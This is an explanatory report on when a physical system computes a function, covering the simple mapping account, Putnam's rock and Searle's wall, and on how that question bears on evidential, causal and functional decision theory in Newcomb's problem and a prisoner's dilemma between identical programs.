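# When a physical system computes a given function, and whether agents control what their algorithms output

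## What the question is and why decision theorists ask it

A physical system computes a function when the processes inside it turn each input into the output that the function assigns to it. For example, a pocket calculator computes addition by taking two numbers and displaying their sum. Philosophers say that such a system "implements" an abstract computation, but they disagree about what implementation requires. The mathematical theory of computation that Turing, Church and others built in the 1930s does not settle the disagreement, because it deals with procedures and machines in the abstract. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, the theory does not cover how abstract computations relate to concrete ones.

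Much of the argument over when a physical system computes a function has been about minds, since many cognitive scientists hold that thinking is a kind of computing. The question also matters to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. One school of decision theorists advises agents to choose as if they controlled the output of a certain function wherever anything computes it. To follow that advice, an agent needs some view about which things compute the function.

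### Functions, algorithms, programs and automata

Addition is a function that assigns a sum to every pair of whole numbers. For example, it assigns 5 to the pair 2 and 3, and 7,336 to the pair 6,288 and 1,048. The function doesn't specify how to get from the pair to the sum.

An algorithm is a procedure for getting there, and addition has many. One is counting: start at 6,288 and go up by one, 1,048 times. Another is the column method that children learn at school, working from right to left and carrying a one where necessary, which takes four columns. The two procedures agree on every pair of numbers, so they compute the same function, though they have hardly a step in common. (Some functions have no algorithm at all. There are uncountably many functions on the whole numbers and only countably many algorithms to go round.)

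A program is a text that states an algorithm in some language, such as Python or Lisp. Two programmers can write out the column method quite differently. An automaton is an abstract machine. The simplest kind, a finite-state automaton, consists of a finite list of states and rules for moving between them, with or without inputs and outputs. The column method needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry". To add 6,288 and 1,048, the automaton starts in "no carry", reads 8 and 8, outputs 6 and moves to "carry". It reads 8 and 4, outputs 3 and stays in "carry". It reads 2 and 0, outputs 3 and returns to "no carry". Finally, it reads 6 and 1 and outputs 7.

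These distinctions help explain what machines do. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a laptop sorting a list of *n* digits. Selection sort, which repeatedly finds the next smallest item, takes time proportional to *n*², while mergesort, which sorts small pieces and merges them, takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. For a thousand items, that is roughly a million steps against ten thousand. Both produce the same sorted list, so the function alone cannot explain why the laptop is slower with selection sort.

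### The simple mapping account

What has to be true of the laptop for it to be running selection sort? The oldest influential answer goes back to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, and it is now known as the simple mapping account. Take a physical system *P* and an abstract machine *M*, whose rules have the form *m*₁ → *m*₂ ("from state *m*₁, go to state *m*₂"). On Curtis-Trudel's formulation, *P* implements *M* just in case two things hold:

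1. There is a way of grouping the microphysical states of *P* into types, and a function *f* that assigns a state of *M* to each type.
2. Whenever *P* is in a state of type *p*₁, with *f*(*p*₁) = *m*₁, and *m*₁ → *m*₂ is one of *M*'s rules, *P* goes into a state of type *p*₂, with *f*(*p*₂) = *m*₂.

The mapping *f* assigns physical states to abstract ones. The physical states have to be grouped first because a physical description usually gives an object uncountably many states, while the adding automaton has two. In an electronic adder, one might group every arrangement of charge in which the voltage on a certain wire is high and map that group to "carry", and map all the arrangements with low voltage to "no carry". If the voltage then rises and falls as the rules for carrying require, the circuit implements the automaton.

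The simple mapping account is appealing because it uses only the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map and fits many sorts of abstract machine. But such mappings are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, passing from temperature *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If we map *T* and *T*+2 to 0, and *T*+1 and *T*+3 to 1, the rock runs through 0, 1, 0, 1. By the simple mapping account, it therefore implements a two-state automaton that flips its digit at each step. Putnam himself later argued, with a theorem, that such mappings exist for every ordinary object and a vast range of computations. The mapping problem is to say which mappings count, given that any system has many and they yield different computations.

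### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The decision-theoretic side of the question starts with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the closed box if and only if the forecast was that she would take only that box.

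| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

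Under the three theories relevant here, an agent should maximise expected utility. To do this, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, adds up the products for each act, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ over what "given the act" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability to select the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had chosen it. Learning that she had one-boxed would make the agent 99% confident that the box is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so she one-boxes.

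Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In the version that uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods, she has a diagram of what causes what. She sets her act in the diagram, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The forecast is not downstream of her act, so the probability *p* she assigns to a full box is the same whichever act she considers. For any *p*, two-boxing beats one-boxing by exactly $1,000. She therefore takes both boxes, and the predictor, having predicted this, has usually left the closed box empty.

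Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the third in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if she were selecting the output of the mathematical function that her decision computes. The calculation resembles CDT's, except that the variable she sets in the diagram is the output of her decision function instead of her act. Her act and the forecast both depend on that variable, so they change together. The totals again come out at $990,000 and $11,000, so she one-boxes.

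Despite this apparent similarity to EDT, FDT recommends a different action when a correlation does not come from a prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent, at least on the standard reading, refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because, in her view, whether she has the lesion does not depend on her decision, whereas a predictor's forecast would. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between forecast and decision subjunctive dependence.

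They explain it with two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. If one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly does too, though neither influences the other. Their behaviour depends on the function they both compute. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, nothing links their colours. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. Causal dependence counts as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

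### Choosing when only one output is possible

CDT and FDT both require an agent to compare several options when she will take only one. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature already rule out the others. Under FDT they are ruled out more strictly, by logic, because a function has only one output for each input. If her decision function outputs "one-box", supposing that it outputs "two-box" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is called a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles.

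In this report, "compatibilism about decision theory" means the view that an agent controls her choice, and can sensibly weigh her options, even though physics or mathematics fixes the output. Philosophers have defended this view, or parts of it, under several names. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, defends "deliberation-compatibilism", the claim that someone can deliberate rationally while believing that conditions beyond her control determine what she will do. Following Derk Pereboom, he sets two conditions. First, the agent must not be certain which option she will take, and must not believe that anything she regards as settled rules out any of them. Second, she must believe that if deliberation led her to judge an option best, she would normally take it.

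An example from Peter van Inwagen shows why the second requirement is needed. Someone in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which. Her ignorance satisfies the first requirement, yet she cannot sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by, because she could not leave by the locked one even if she chose it. (She can deliberate about which handle to try.) A determinist choosing a shirt is in a different position, because he believes he would put on whichever shirt he judged best. Caruso writes only about causal determinism, but neither requirement seems to depend on whether the laws of nature or the laws of arithmetic fix the outcome, so his position could easily be extended to FDT. The argument over control is about whether it should be extended that far.

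The better-known compatibilism is the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains that this thesis is often presented as one about moral responsibility, because most philosophers take free will to be necessary for it. The question here does not concern blame, and one could reject that thesis and still think it worthwhile to compare two boxes. Caruso argues that being the source of one's actions means different things for deliberation and for free will.

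Determinism alone can make it hard to say what an agent should choose. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) describe a case in which Simone is offered a bet on a proposition about the past. She is 99% sure it is true. If it is, she wins a car by betting, and if it isn't, she loses $10. But she knows that if the proposition is true, then together with the laws of nature it determines that she will not bet. By ordinary causal reasoning she should accept, because the past is almost certainly as she thinks, she can't affect it, and the car is worth far more than $10. Yet she can bet without breaking a law of nature only if the proposition is false, in which case she loses. Sandgren and Williamson conclude that she should give no weight to outcomes she knows would violate the laws. They grant that she is in some sense able to bet, but what she is able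 to do, or is responsible for, is a separate question from what it is rational for her to do.

### Where the two disputes meet

FDT's distinctive advice rests on a short argument. The agent controls the output of her decision function. Something else, such as a predictor's model of her, also computes that function, so she controls the function's output there too. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later defence of FDT, makes the argument in almost the same words about an agent and her psychological twin: you control your algorithm, your twin runs the same one, and therefore you control hers.

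Every link in the argument depends on a fact about which physical systems compute which functions. The first requires that there be a single function that this brain or machine is computing. The second requires that a separate physical system be computing the same function. For the conclusion to guide a choice, the agent also needs a way to find out which other systems are computing it.

It is not even clear which abstract object the two systems are supposed to share. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to a function and allow that the two calculators may differ in design, so a machine that counts and a machine that works in columns would be linked. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a web primer on the family of theories that includes FDT, refers instead to "the logical output of your decision algorithm". *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the slogan "Intervene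 on your algorithm, not on your action", and concedes that a full theory would need an account of when two algorithms are similar enough. Similarity matters because a predictor seldom runs an exact copy of the agent it predicts.

A good forecasting record is not a substitute either. In the same paper's example, a predictor goes by eye colour alone, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the agent has blue eyes. The forecast may be as reliable as in the original puzzle, but it doesn't depend on her decision function, so an FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. Her choice changes because the predictor works differently, even though the payoffs are the same. FDT's equations can't be used to find out how the predictor works. They take as given a diagram of what depends on what, and Yudkowsky and Soares call drawing that diagram from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the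 theory. They also say they are neutral about whether computations exist as abstract objects. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide whether to draw an arrow from the decision function to the predictor and none to the lesion.

This reasoning can fail in two ways. The first is that too many systems compute the function. If every sufficiently complicated object implements every computation, then the diseased artery implements the smoker's decision function, and so does the table under the boxes. Shared computation could then no longer explain why FDT treats predictors differently from lesions, which is what separated it from EDT.

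The second is that no fact settles which function a system computes. This could happen even if computers were rare and everyone agreed on which objects were computers. A device might go through definite physical changes that count as computing one function on one reading of its states and a different function on another, with nothing in the device to favour either reading. William MacAskill raises an objection of this sort to FDT, using the example of two calculators with opposite conventions for the minus sign. If an agent were in the same position, advice to choose the output of her function would not specify which function was meant.

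Both worries are still current. Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, finds it harder than one would expect to justify the simple claim that a laptop computes and a bucket of water does not. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini trace both failures to arbitrary groupings of physical states. They would allow a grouping only if each physical state carries exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it stands for. The warming rock fails that test because its temperature shows whether the current 0 is the first or the second, which the digit 0 alone does not show.

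## Two identical computers in a prisoner's dilemma: can a fixed output be controlled?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version for two copies of one computer program, and this case most convinces him that causal decision theory is wrong. You are a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, puts it far away, and runs both of you on the same inputs, down to the whiteboard and markers in your simulated rooms. Each of you must either send the other a million dollars ("cooperate") or take a thousand dollars for yourself ("defect"). You get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate, $1,000 if you both defect, $1,001,000 if only you defect, and nothing if only you cooperate.

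| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures match those in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the closed box. No signal can pass between the rooms before both of you have chosen, and yet the two programs cannot come apart. Whatever you write on your whiteboard appears on your twin's. Carlsmith asks you to imagine a prize of ten million dollars for making the boards differ. You would fail, because any trick that occurs to you occurs to your twin at the same step. (Tossing a coin wouldn't help, since the simulated coins would land the same way.)

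Under CDT you defect, just as you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because you hold the probability of your twin's choice fixed. Carlsmith objects to the expected payoffs CDT compares. Suppose you are 99% sure that your twin will defect. CDT then values cooperating at 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, and defecting at $11,000. But you know that if you cooperate you will get $1 million, so $10,000 is the wrong figure.

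Under EDT you cooperate, because your choice is conclusive evidence of your twin's. Cooperating is therefore worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. FDT gives the same values, but it does so because your twin's choice depends on the same function as yours.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He agrees that twins who cooperate fare better, but he still thinks the rational choice against a clone is to defect. He suggests that you could build agents that cooperate by making them care about each other, which changes the payoffs without changing CDT.

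### From your output to your twin's

The argument for FDT's advice in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, has three steps:

1. You control the output of your algorithm, since you are free to cooperate or defect.
2. Your twin runs the same algorithm.
3. Therefore you control the output of your twin's algorithm.

Some people infer that the correlation between your act and your twin's is not spurious, and that you should consider it when you decide what to do.

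A journal draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* refers to "control over your algorithm," while the conference version refers to control over the algorithm's output. If you controlled which algorithm you ran, nothing would follow about your twin, who could keep running the old one. The inference works only if the algorithm stays the same while its output varies. But an algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. So the argument is valid only if its opening premise means that you control a mathematical fact.

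### The consequence argument, with arithmetic in place of physics

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known case that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the distant past together with the laws of nature. We have no choice about the distant past or the laws, so we have no choice about our acts. The argument relies on a transfer rule: if no one has a choice about *p*, and no one has a choice about whether *p* leads to *q*, then no one has a choice about *q*.

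An incompatibilist can make the same argument about a program. Let *f* be the function you are computing and *x* your input, and suppose *f*(*x*) is "defect".

1. No one has a choice about mathematical truths, so you have no choice about whether *f*(*x*) = "defect".
2. No one has a choice about which function her body computes, so you have no choice about whether yours is computing *f* on *x*.
3. Necessarily, if *f*(*x*) = "defect", anything that computes *f* on *x* outputs "defect".
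4. Therefore you have no choice about whether you output "defect".

The argument above starts from a real necessity, whereas the fatalist starts only from a truth about what you will do and concludes that you must do it. Philosophers generally reject the fatalist's inference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains, truth is not the same as necessity. But the real necessity in the argument above covers only the function. Although *f*(*x*) = "defect" is necessarily true, this machine could have output something else, since someone could have loaded a different program, so the argument relies heavily on line 2.

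One reply is to deny that lack of choice transfers in this way. Thomas McKay and David Johnson gave a counterexample to van Inwagen's original rule. Suppose you have a coin and never toss it. You had no choice about its not landing heads, because you couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. But you did have a choice about whether it landed neither way, since you could have tossed it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and rebuilt his argument on a stricter notion of having no choice. Schwarz makes a similar observation about causal control in *Decision-making under determinism*. You can't causally affect other people's past actions or the laws of nature, but in a deterministic world the past and the laws together entail what you will do. Facts outside your causal control can therefore entail facts within it.

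This reply weakens the argument about programs less than it weakens the original. In the coin case, and in the case of the past and the laws, two contingent facts together guarantee something that neither guarantees alone. Here one of the two facts is a necessary truth. The only contingent fact is that your body is computing *f* on *x*, and that fact guarantees your output by itself. It is hard to believe that you could have a choice about the output but no choice about whether your body is computing *f* on *x*.

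However, line 2 is then more disputable than it looks. Saying that a machine is computing *f* on *x* already implies what it will output, and nobody who thinks you are free to cooperate will grant that you have no choice about that. The incompatibilist could instead appeal to a fact you clearly can't control, such as the fact that someone loaded a certain program on Monday. But that program leads to Friday's output only if the hardware keeps obeying the laws of physics in between. The argument then needs this second contingent fact, which brings back the doubts about the transfer rule.

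Another reply analyses ability as dependence on deliberation. On this view, you could have cooperated if you would have done so had your deliberation favoured it. The usual objection is that you couldn't have deliberated differently either. That is a serious worry for questions about blame, but it seems less serious for the question of whether to bother weighing your options. Two deterministic programs might both defect, though only one of them does so because of its calculations. The first works out the payoff of each act and outputs the better one. The second does the same calculation but outputs "defect" whatever the result. If we raise the reward for cooperating far enough, the first program will cooperate and the second will still defect. The first arrives at its output by deliberating, whereas deliberation makes no difference to the second's output, just as it makes no difference to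 whether van Inwagen's man leaves by a locked door.

That is a reasonable sense in which an agent can control a fixed output, but it isn't enough for FDT. Control in this sense means that the agent would have chosen differently if the payoffs had been different. To compare two options, the agent has to consider what would happen if it chose differently with the payoffs as they are.

### Two readings of "had I chosen otherwise"

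Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* poses this problem with a robot that learns its own source code, A. The robot believes it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot still wants to say that it could have done Y. The problem is to explain what the world would have been like if it had.

On one reading, the robot would have been running A, and A would have output Y. This is FDT's counterpossible, which keeps the program fixed but changes the mathematics, so the imagined world contains a contradiction. On the reading Taylor came to prefer, which she calls policy-dependent source code, the robot would have been running a different program, B, and would have found B when it looked. This reading keeps the mathematics fixed but requires a different past, because somebody must have programmed B. FDT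 in effect rejects line 1 of the incompatibilist's argument, and Taylor rejects line 2. Traditional compatibilists face a similar choice between denying that the laws are fixed and denying that the past is, and *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that both options have drawbacks.

The two readings agree about Carlsmith's twins, because if you had been a different program before the copying, your twin would have been a copy of that program. They disagree when two programs compute the same function without a common origin, for example when engineers in Paris and Tokyo write them independently. On FDT's reading, if the Paris program had output something else, the Tokyo program would have too. On Taylor's reading, imagining a different program in Paris gives us no obvious reason to imagine a different one in Tokyo. Control over distant systems would depend on their shared history on Taylor's reading,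 which is much closer to ordinary causal thinking.

In a reply to Taylor, Abram Demski pointed out that her reading doesn't specify which other program to imagine. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite that experience. The most likely world containing such a program might differ in other ways, and might even have a large prize on the right. The robot could then go right for no good reason. Taylor answered that under FDT the robot has to imagine something even stranger, that a program built to get the most reward takes 5 over 10. She grants that her theory is not worked out, and expects it to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the sort of agent you are as a consequence of what you do. That similarity would be a problem for anyone who prefers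 FDT for its verdict on the smoking lesion.

Taylor also considers "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot doesn't know yet which act it will take, and it reasons about what follows from each. Taylor objects that an act still open to one agent may already be settled for another with more time to compute, so they have no common basis for judging whether it was a good one.

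Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues against counterpossibles. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. If FDT agents reasoned like that, they could conclude anything, including that the closed box in Newcomb's problem would contain a round square. Their probabilities would also be incoherent, because they would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that the axioms refute. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed. Supposing that a function gives a different output in this problem might change its output in another problem, and FDT could then recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act there. Schwarz wonders why an agent couldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents are possible, so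 that supposition involves no contradiction. It is similar to Taylor's proposal.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT has the same problem, because it asks the agent to imagine her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine a world in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. On his reading, the standard versions of CDT never evaluate an impossible option.

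He is right about ordinary cases, I think most causal decision theorists would say, though his own position has an exception.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he recalls that he once proposed impossible worlds himself, for a puzzle by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the puzzle, you must affirm or deny a deterministic theory of physics, and you want to speak the truth. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, explain that CDT recommends denying the theory however good the evidence for it. On the usual way of assessing counterfactuals, if the theory is true and you had acted otherwise, the laws would have been different.

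### Control over the past

A similar situation arises across time if you are copied on Monday and choose on Friday. Monday's program and data already determine Friday's output, even if nobody has worked it out. Carlsmith argues that if you are free to choose on Friday, you are free to choose what Monday's program was always going to output. You could check by running a backup locked away on Monday, which would do whatever you had done. You haven't changed the past, since the backup's output never switches from one thing to another. But Carlsmith thinks you control that output in roughly the way anyone in a deterministic world controls the future.

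Swenson, in *Compatibilism and Control over the Past*, uses the same connection to argue in the opposite direction. In his example, James knows that one of two complete descriptions of the past and the laws is true. In one, a billionaire gave a large sum to famine relief yesterday and James raises his hand now. In the other, neither happens. Raising his hand would take almost no effort, but James doesn't do it. Swenson argues that if James was free to raise his hand, he is surely to blame for not doing so. But he could be to blame only if he controlled whether the billionaire donated yesterday, and nobody controls the past without backward causation. Swenson concludes that James was not free, and that moral responsibility is incompatible with determinism.

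Swenson also tries to state when control passes from one thing to another, which the argument in *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves unstated. A simple principle would be that you control an event if you control an act and know that the event occurs if and only if you perform the act. But suppose Chris has decided to wear a red hat only if he sees Aaron wearing one. Chris may know that their hats will match, but he controls whether they match, not which hat Aaron wears. Swenson therefore adds the condition that you must not control whether the act and the event match.

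The repaired principle seems to favour FDT, because even ten million dollars would not enable you to break the match with your twin. A causal decision theorist could reply that if you had cooperated, your twin would still have defected, so the match would have broken. Whether the principle applies therefore depends on what would have happened if you had chosen otherwise, which was already the point in dispute.

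Swenson's argument is weaker against compatibilism about decision theory than against compatibilism about blame. One can agree that James lacks the control that blame requires and still advise him to raise his hand because, as Swenson observes, James knows that in every scenario where he raises his hand, the billionaire gave the money.

### Whether reliable prediction removes the choice

Some philosophers would say there is no choice here to give advice about. Howard Sobel argued that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open to her. A stronger version of this claim, common in online discussions of Newcomb's problem, covers any predictor who beats chance however hard you try to outwit him. On that view, asking what you should choose is like asking what an already wired circuit should output.

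Pruss reaches a related conclusion working within CDT. He imagines Fred, who has your interests at heart and knows everything except your choice and its effects. Ideally, you would choose the act that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. But if determinism is true, Fred's knowledge already rules out all but one of your options, and there is no answer to how pleased he would be to hear that you chose one of the others. Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism can't consistently deliberate as CDT requires.

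Sandgren and Williamson reply to Sobel that a deterministic world always contains, in effect, an infallible predictor, so his reasoning would rule out all choices, not only those in strange cases. The example of the two computers supports their reply. If we delete the second computer, your program still goes through exactly the same steps. A successful prediction may reveal that your output was fixed, but the prediction isn't what fixes it. It would be odd if you made a choice when you were alone but not when a copy was running light-years away.

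The causal decision theorist James Joyce holds a more careful version of the view. He allows choices in a deterministic world but denies that you face one when the description of your options includes the facts that determine what you do. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a pair of bets whose payoffs depend on such facts. Barbara is almost certain of a hypothesis on which the first bet loses $100, while Ian is almost certain of one on which it wins $200. If we say that neither has a decision to make, we ignore this difference, which obviously matters to what each should do.

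### A causal theory that cooperates

Their alternative is Selective Causal Decision Theory, a repair of CDT, which they test on another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Past. Let *P* be a proposition about the past and the laws. The first bet pays $10 if *P* is true and $1 if it is false. The second pays $2 if *P* is true and loses you $10 if it is false. The first bet is better either way, so CDT recommends it. But you know that you will take the second bet if *P* is true and the first if *P* is false. The only outcomes consistent with the laws are therefore winning $1 with the first bet and winning $2 with the second.

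Under the repaired theory, you first rule out each combination of act and circumstances that you know would break a law of nature. For each act, you then divide your confidence among the remaining circumstances and calculate expected utility as CDT does. Here the first bet comes to $1 and the second to $2, so you take the second.

The procedure also appears to make the twins cooperate. You know that the two programs started in the same state and that the laws take them through the same steps, so it would break a law for one to cooperate while the other defects. Once you rule out the two outcomes where they differ, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. You reach this answer without supposing that mathematics is different or claiming anything about what either machine computes.

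However, the result may be fragile. Sandgren and Williamson want to keep two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where an ordinary predictor could be wrong without any violation of the laws of nature. They leave open whether you must be certain, know, or only be confident that an outcome is unlawful before you exclude it. If you must be certain, a one-in-a-million chance of a hardware fault in one twin means you must consider all four outcomes, and you defect. Similarly, Swenson feels that James should raise his hand when the connection is guaranteed, but feels this much less strongly at 99.999%. He admits that this difference seems strange.

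Ahmed argues that such a line can't hold, because any fallible predictor amounts to a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. Soares argues similarly that if we separate the cases where the predictor is accurate from those where it isn't, the theories will disagree only about the former. Sandgren and Williamson reply that we can't legitimately calculate with "the predictor is right" as a circumstance, since it doesn't specify what each of your acts would bring about. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's theory can guarantee two-boxing in every version of the problem.

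### Which thing is "you"?

Carlsmith describes the case as if you were one of the twins. He says you and your twin are each other's puppets, and he finds this deeply weird. Soares wrote to him that the weirdness comes from using "you" for a single body. Soares thinks that if two copies have seen exactly the same things, there is no further fact about which one is you. On his view, you are the pattern they share, so you act in both places.

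Soares adds that in most real cases, two people share a small decision procedure rather than a whole mind. They may handle a simple game in the same way and still draw different pictures on a whiteboard. He compares this to a case where someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the answer. Later, you work out whether 1,331 is prime, which includes the same check. It would be odd to say that your longer calculation was responsible for the bet. Likewise, Soares says that he, as a whole person, doesn't control the past. In his view, his decision procedure controls what happens after each point where something runs it, and some of those points may be earlier in time than he is.

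Carlsmith asked Soares if he didn't control the algorithm's output. Soares answered that the algorithm controls him, and that however hard he tries, he cannot make it two-box. Carlsmith found this way of speaking coherent but suspected they were arguing over words.

The argument about the twins depends on what "you" refers to. If it refers to a body, the incompatibilist can attack the claim that you control your algorithm's output. If it refers to the algorithm, the claim is nearly trivial, since nothing else determines what an algorithm outputs. But then you no longer control somebody else's choice, because there is only one chooser. You would also need to know which algorithm you are, and nothing in a brain or a computer marks which part is the relevant one.

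### What it takes to run the same algorithm

For exact copies, the premise that your twin runs the same algorithm is safe, because the two machines go through the same physical changes. Any mapping from voltages to abstract states that applies to one machine also applies to the other. Your twin would press the same button as you even if you were wrong about which function you compute, or if there were no fact of the matter.

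The premise depends on the mapping problem once the machines differ. If your twin runs on another make of chip, which represents 1 by a low voltage where yours uses a high one, the physical changes no longer match. To say that both machines run the same algorithm, we have to map two different sets of physical states to one set of abstract states, and we need some reason to think those mappings are the right ones. *Cheating Death in Damascus* needs such a reason more often than Carlsmith does, because its twin runs only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm.

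Inputs raise the same difficulty even when the hardware is identical. Carlsmith considers giving you a blue hat and your twin a red one. If the function takes in everything the program receives, you and your twin are computing it on different inputs, and mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that the outputs match. If the function takes in only the table of payoffs, your inputs are still the same. Both descriptions fit the same machine. A light indicating that your twin has already chosen is a harder case, since some agents would treat it as irrelevant and others would defect because of it.

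Any standard for when two systems compute the same function must also exclude the warming rock and the table under your computer. Otherwise, you would control them just as you control your twin.

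## Putnam's rock: does every object run every program?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the theorem covers rocks, walls, tables and almost everything else. Philosophers call this a triviality argument, which is an argument that, on a given account of computation, nearly every system implements nearly every computation.

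Putnam was writing about minds. Many people in artificial intelligence have held that anything running the right program has a mind. On that view, if rocks run every program, they have minds.

### The theorem

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and has no inputs or outputs. He considers an arbitrary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. If the automaton changes state once a minute, the rock has to go through the sequence ABABABA to run it.

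The proof relies on the rock never being in the same total state twice, where a total state is its exact physical condition. Putnam defends this assumption by arguing that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and keep changing it. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) accepts the assumption but points out that influences from several sources might cancel out. Even if they sometimes did, the theorem would still apply to every object that never repeats a state, and that would still be a problem.

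Let *s*₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, *s*₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to *s*₇. Because no total state recurs, the rock's total state at every moment belongs to exactly one of these sets. We can then define two broader states: the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. We map *a* to A and *b* to B.

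| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Broader state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has gone through the required sequence of states. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. We list the states the automaton would go through, then group the rock's minutes to match. The simple mapping account requires only a mapping under which the physical changes mirror the abstract ones, so it implies that the rock implements all of these automata.

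Most people's first complaint is that *a* and *b* are not real states of the rock, only arbitrary collections. Chalmers doesn't rely on this complaint, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out *a* and *b*. Anderson and Piccinini try to draw one by testing how much information each physical state carries. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that legitimate physical states are often collections too. A desktop computer's states, for example, group electrical signals in many different components. Another complaint is that the rock's states change their meaning with the time of day. Chalmers replies that this misreads the proof, because Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out sets of physical conditions, and whether the rock is in one of those conditions doesn't depend on the time.

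### Searle's wall

Two years after Putnam's book, John Searle made a similar claim with a much less technical argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He adds that if the wall is big enough, it is running every other program too.

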